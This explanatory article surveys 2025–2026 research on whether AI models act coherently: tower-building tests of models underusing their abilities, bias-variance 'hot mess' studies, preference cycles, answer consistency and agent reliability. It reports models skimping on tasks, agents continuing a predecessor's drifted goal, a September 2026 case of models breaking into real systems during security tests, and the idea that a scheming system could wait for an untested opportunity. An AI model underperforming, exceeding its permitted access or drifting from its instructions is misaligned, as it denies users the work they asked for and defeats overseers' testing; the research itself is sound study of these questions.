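In a made-up example, a model has to build a tall tower and builds one of 17 cm. Choosing blocks at random would give 14 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it fully used its abilities. Its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75. A less able model that builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

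In the simplest of the real tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure them any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. If two blocks are 9 cm and 8 cm high, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred.

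In a second task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build these towers, while random moves sometimes replaced its own and Wikipedia excerpts interrupted it. The fourth was like the third, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

To estimate how well the model would perform if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For the tall-tower task, they asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

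They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

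The length of a conversation can also make models do worse. To check for this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time, all in one conversation, before asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

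More able models did not always score higher. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers as instructed, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its score. Still, the models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

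The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks, so a model that was equally careless on every task would seem to be using all its ability. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well models served the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly as well, in which case a model that measures each block once may be balancing two goals rather than pursuing one badly.

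### A survey about hot messes

Two years earlier, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had used a survey to investigate whether smarter things behave more coherently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and organisations. Five people ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

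The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined two ideas. Raters had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company may have many aims without working against itself, so it could score low on the first and high on the second. Raters may also have mistaken plans they did not understand for a lack of planning. The survey was a pilot and recorded the impressions of only 11 people.

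### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, looked for the same pattern in the errors of AI models. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way every time, whereas a "hot mess" would go wrong in different ways. They therefore ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

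Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

One of their tasks was to fix software bugs, and they checked which tests each repaired program passed. If 27 of 30 attempts pass a test, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives an average of 0.9. The bias² is then (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of the error.

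| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The other tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about a model's own attitudes, for example towards being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

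When models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, but the pattern also appeared across different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Yet allowing the models more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every case except Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps long reasoning is partly a sign that a model's reasoning has already gone wrong, and not only a cause of inconsistency.

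As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but as networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that networks learn the right goal faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the smaller networks seem to have missed the lowest point because they strayed from the path and got stuck, which would be a lack of skill and no reason to think they had a different goal.

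### A large share of a small error

Critics replied that a share of error does not measure the error's size. For a single test like this, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises whenever the model improves. If 999 attempts in 1,000 passed the test, the error-incoherence would be 0.999, even though the model would be extremely reliable. The first and last rows of the table have the same variance, but one has nine times the error-incoherence of the other.

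Hägele and colleagues could reasonably answer that they wanted to know what kind of errors remain, however few. If a model fails a test once in a thousand attempts, the failure is unlikely to be part of a plan to fail that test. But this inference applies only to the situations that researchers try. A system waiting for an opportunity that never arose in testing would show only its ordinary mistakes.

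In a revised blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues say the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent, and call the result about long tasks their most robust finding.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with the scores for multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the highest possible error-incoherence score, 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. They remeasured three families of open models in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On all four measures, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions.

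This is a strong objection to the claim that larger models are more of a hot mess, but a weaker one to the result about longer reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. Lower accuracy should tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence increased on those questions.

A system can also pursue its assigned goal by bad means, a case that the contrast between a wrong goal and a hot mess leaves out. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It found recklessness "in the narrow pursuit of a task" but no evidence of goals beyond that task.

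### Giving the same answer twice

Graham and colleagues also tested more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They asked 175 questions 20 times each and had another model sort the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread of the answers is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

and e^H is roughly the number of different positions the model takes. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, H is 0.20 and e^H is 1.22. If the answers split evenly between two positions, e^H is 2.

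The 16 ordinary chat models averaged only 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions produced no contradiction. But Graham and colleagues had chosen clear questions on which a model should have a firm view, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. A consistent agent may give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent does not care about the answer, like Dennett's diner, who has no view on how many baked beans to order. The results therefore show that the models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, but not how consistent they are on other kinds.

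The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that were further trained on narrow material. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was when asked to describe itself 20 times. It had also become worse at mathematics, so lost ability might explain some of its inconsistency. But most of the retrained models contradicted themselves more often than before even though they did about as well at mathematics. Models of similar ability can therefore differ a good deal in consistency, depending on their training.

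### Preferences that fit together

A model's preferences may form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A person with such preferences about cheese might keep paying to swap one cheese for another. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices. Two of the eight are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

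Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for cycles in the choices of 20 models. The models had to start work on whichever task they chose, so their choices had consequences. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had found the same for preferences that models only stated.

But an agent with more consistent preferences may be less devoted to its assigned task. Wang and colleagues also let the models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. More capable models favoured the short version more for tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. If measuring the same block nine times is similarly tedious, a more capable model might more consistently prefer not to do it.

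*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test than looking for cycles. It varied one option in steps to see whether models' preferences moved steadily in the right direction. For example, a model that prefers a 10% fall in poverty to a new kayak should not choose the kayak over a 20% fall. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test on the following shares of 100 series:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
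|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the middle-sized one did best with and without it. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model does not always have more coherent preferences than a smaller one, and that a model can pass one test of coherence while often failing another.

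A model's stated preferences may also be coherent without being goals that guide its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each subject, tested on choices not used to construct it, correctly predicted about 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes. But Wang and colleagues report that trying to use these preferences to improve the models' performance had no reliable effect.

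### Keeping to a task when conditions change

Agents have to act over many steps, often in conditions they did not expect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistent 15 models were, how well they coped with changes and how well they could tell when they were likely to fail. The models were released over about two years, and in that time accuracy improved considerably but reliability only slightly.

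One measure of consistency, for a task that a model completes with probability p, is (2p − 1)². A model that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds 10% of the time, because each usually gets the same result from one attempt to the next. If a model improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and rises again only if the model improves further. This may help explain why larger models can become more consistent on easy tasks but less consistent on hard ones, where they may have only begun to succeed some of the time.

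*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks with and without added hazards. The five models that did best without hazards completed 92.9% of tasks without them and 46.3% with them, a drop of 46.7 points. The five that did worst dropped by only 24.5 points, but they had completed fewer tasks to begin with. On average, both the five best models and the full group still completed about half of the tasks they had completed without hazards.

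For every model that had four attempts at each task, the hazards reduced performance more through tasks it now failed every time than through tasks it now completed only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of tasks at the first attempt without hazards, but only 44% with them, even when one success in four attempts was enough. The study treats tasks that a model always fails as beyond its ability. But by Everitt and colleagues' reasoning, the model may have the ability to do some of these tasks and consistently fail to use it.

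An agent can also begin with the right goal and gradually abandon it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of making as much profit as possible for an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal well, even when pressured to pursue another. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, and could see what it had done, they often kept acting as it had. They may have treated its actions as evidence of what the task was. If so, they were still pursuing a goal consistently, but not the one in their instructions.
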